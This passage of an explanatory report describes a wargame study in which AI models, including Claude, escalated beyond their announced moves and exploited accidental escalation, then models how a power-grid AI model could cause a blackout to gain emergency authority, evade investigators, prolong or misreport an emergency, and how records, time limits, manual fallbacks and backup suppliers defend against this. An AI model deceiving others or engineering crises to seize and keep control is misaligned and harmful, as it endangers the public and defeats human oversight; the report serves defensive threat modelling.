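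Some of the models' behavior resembled parts of a crisis plan. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which gave opponents reason to trust it. In the middle of the escalation scale, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. Claude also took advantage of its own accidents, which is close to exploiting a crisis one didn't mean to cause. It reasoned that an opponent who didn't know a move had been accidental might see Claude's next, deliberate move as part of the same strategy.

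These results are better evidence of how models behave once a crisis has begun than of whether they would start one. Every game began with the two powers already in conflict. The models played national leaders, some of whom Payne had described as unpredictable or willing to take risks, and a model that follows such a description well will look reckless. Their opponents were other models, which may be easier or harder to deceive than people.

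There were only 21 games, and the ones with deadlines used different scenarios from the ones without. Payne therefore can't completely separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario, though GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across several scenarios. Developers have also released much more capable models since.

Imitation could explain part of what happened. Payne comments that some of the models' remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable could come straight from a book on nuclear strategy by the economist Thomas Schelling. Payne thinks the models worked out much of this reasoning from the situation, since the instructions didn't teach them the finer points of nuclear strategy. But models trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War might produce the same remarks by imitating it. The distinction matters less to the people who run a real power grid, because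 a system could do the same damage either way.

### What would narrow or widen the range

People can make a crisis less attractive by weakening any of the four links, but some links matter more than others. For the well-placed grid assistant, a crisis is better than complying if *s* is below about 0.24. This limit falls to about 0.14 if people halve the chance that the company responds as predicted, the chance that the assistant receives the new authority, or the chance that it keeps that authority. Halving its chance of escaping identification lowers the limit further, to just under 0.10, because an assistant that is identified loses what it had before as well as failing to gain authority. Halving all four chances lowers the limit to about 0.013.

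The speed of an investigation also matters, since an AI might need only a short period of control to make itself hard to remove. Suppose the assistant needs ten days, and investigators have the same chance of identifying it each day until they succeed. The assistant gets its ten days 79% of the time if half of such investigations succeed within 30 days, but only 25% of the time if half succeed within five. Companies can speed up investigations by keeping records where the assistant can't change them and agreeing in advance to share them. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit within a day of combining their records.

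Time limits on emergency powers make new authority harder to keep. A fixed date is safer than a rule that the assistant stays in control until the emergency ends, because an assistant that runs the grid might be able to prolong the emergency or falsely report that it is continuing. But a fixed date also gives an assistant that is about to lose control a reason to cause another blackout. That would be risky for the assistant, because if it has an even chance of escaping identification each time, it gets away with two blackouts only a quarter of the time. The company could reduce the incentive further by requiring its engineers to decide on any extension without the assistant's advice.

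Manual fallbacks, which let people run the system themselves, make two steps of the assistant's plan less likely to succeed. If engineers can run the power stations by hand, they have less reason to choose automatic control. They can also disconnect a suspect assistant with little disruption, so they can act on weaker evidence. If a manual fallback halved both the chance of automatic control and the assistant's chance of escaping the investigation, the limit on *s* would fall from 0.24 to about 0.05.

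Manual fallbacks cost money, and engineers lose the skill to use them without practice. The expense and the practice become harder to justify as automation gets more reliable. Some emergencies also develop too fast for manual control, so the company will need some kind of automatic system for those.

With a second supplier, the company could switch to another developer's product in an emergency, so an assistant that caused a blackout would be less likely to benefit from it. A product built on the same model wouldn't provide the same protection, since it might share the assistant's goal and make the same recommendations. A simple automatic controller with no language model might be a better backup than either.

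Backup AI systems are getting cheaper. The Decoder reports that in one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, open models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. A long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. These figures are for attacking a network, so they are only a rough guide to how well open models would help in an emergency. The lower prices also mean that many more people can afford to attack a power company. Investigators would then have more suspects after a blackout, and an AI assistant that caused it could more easily escape blame.
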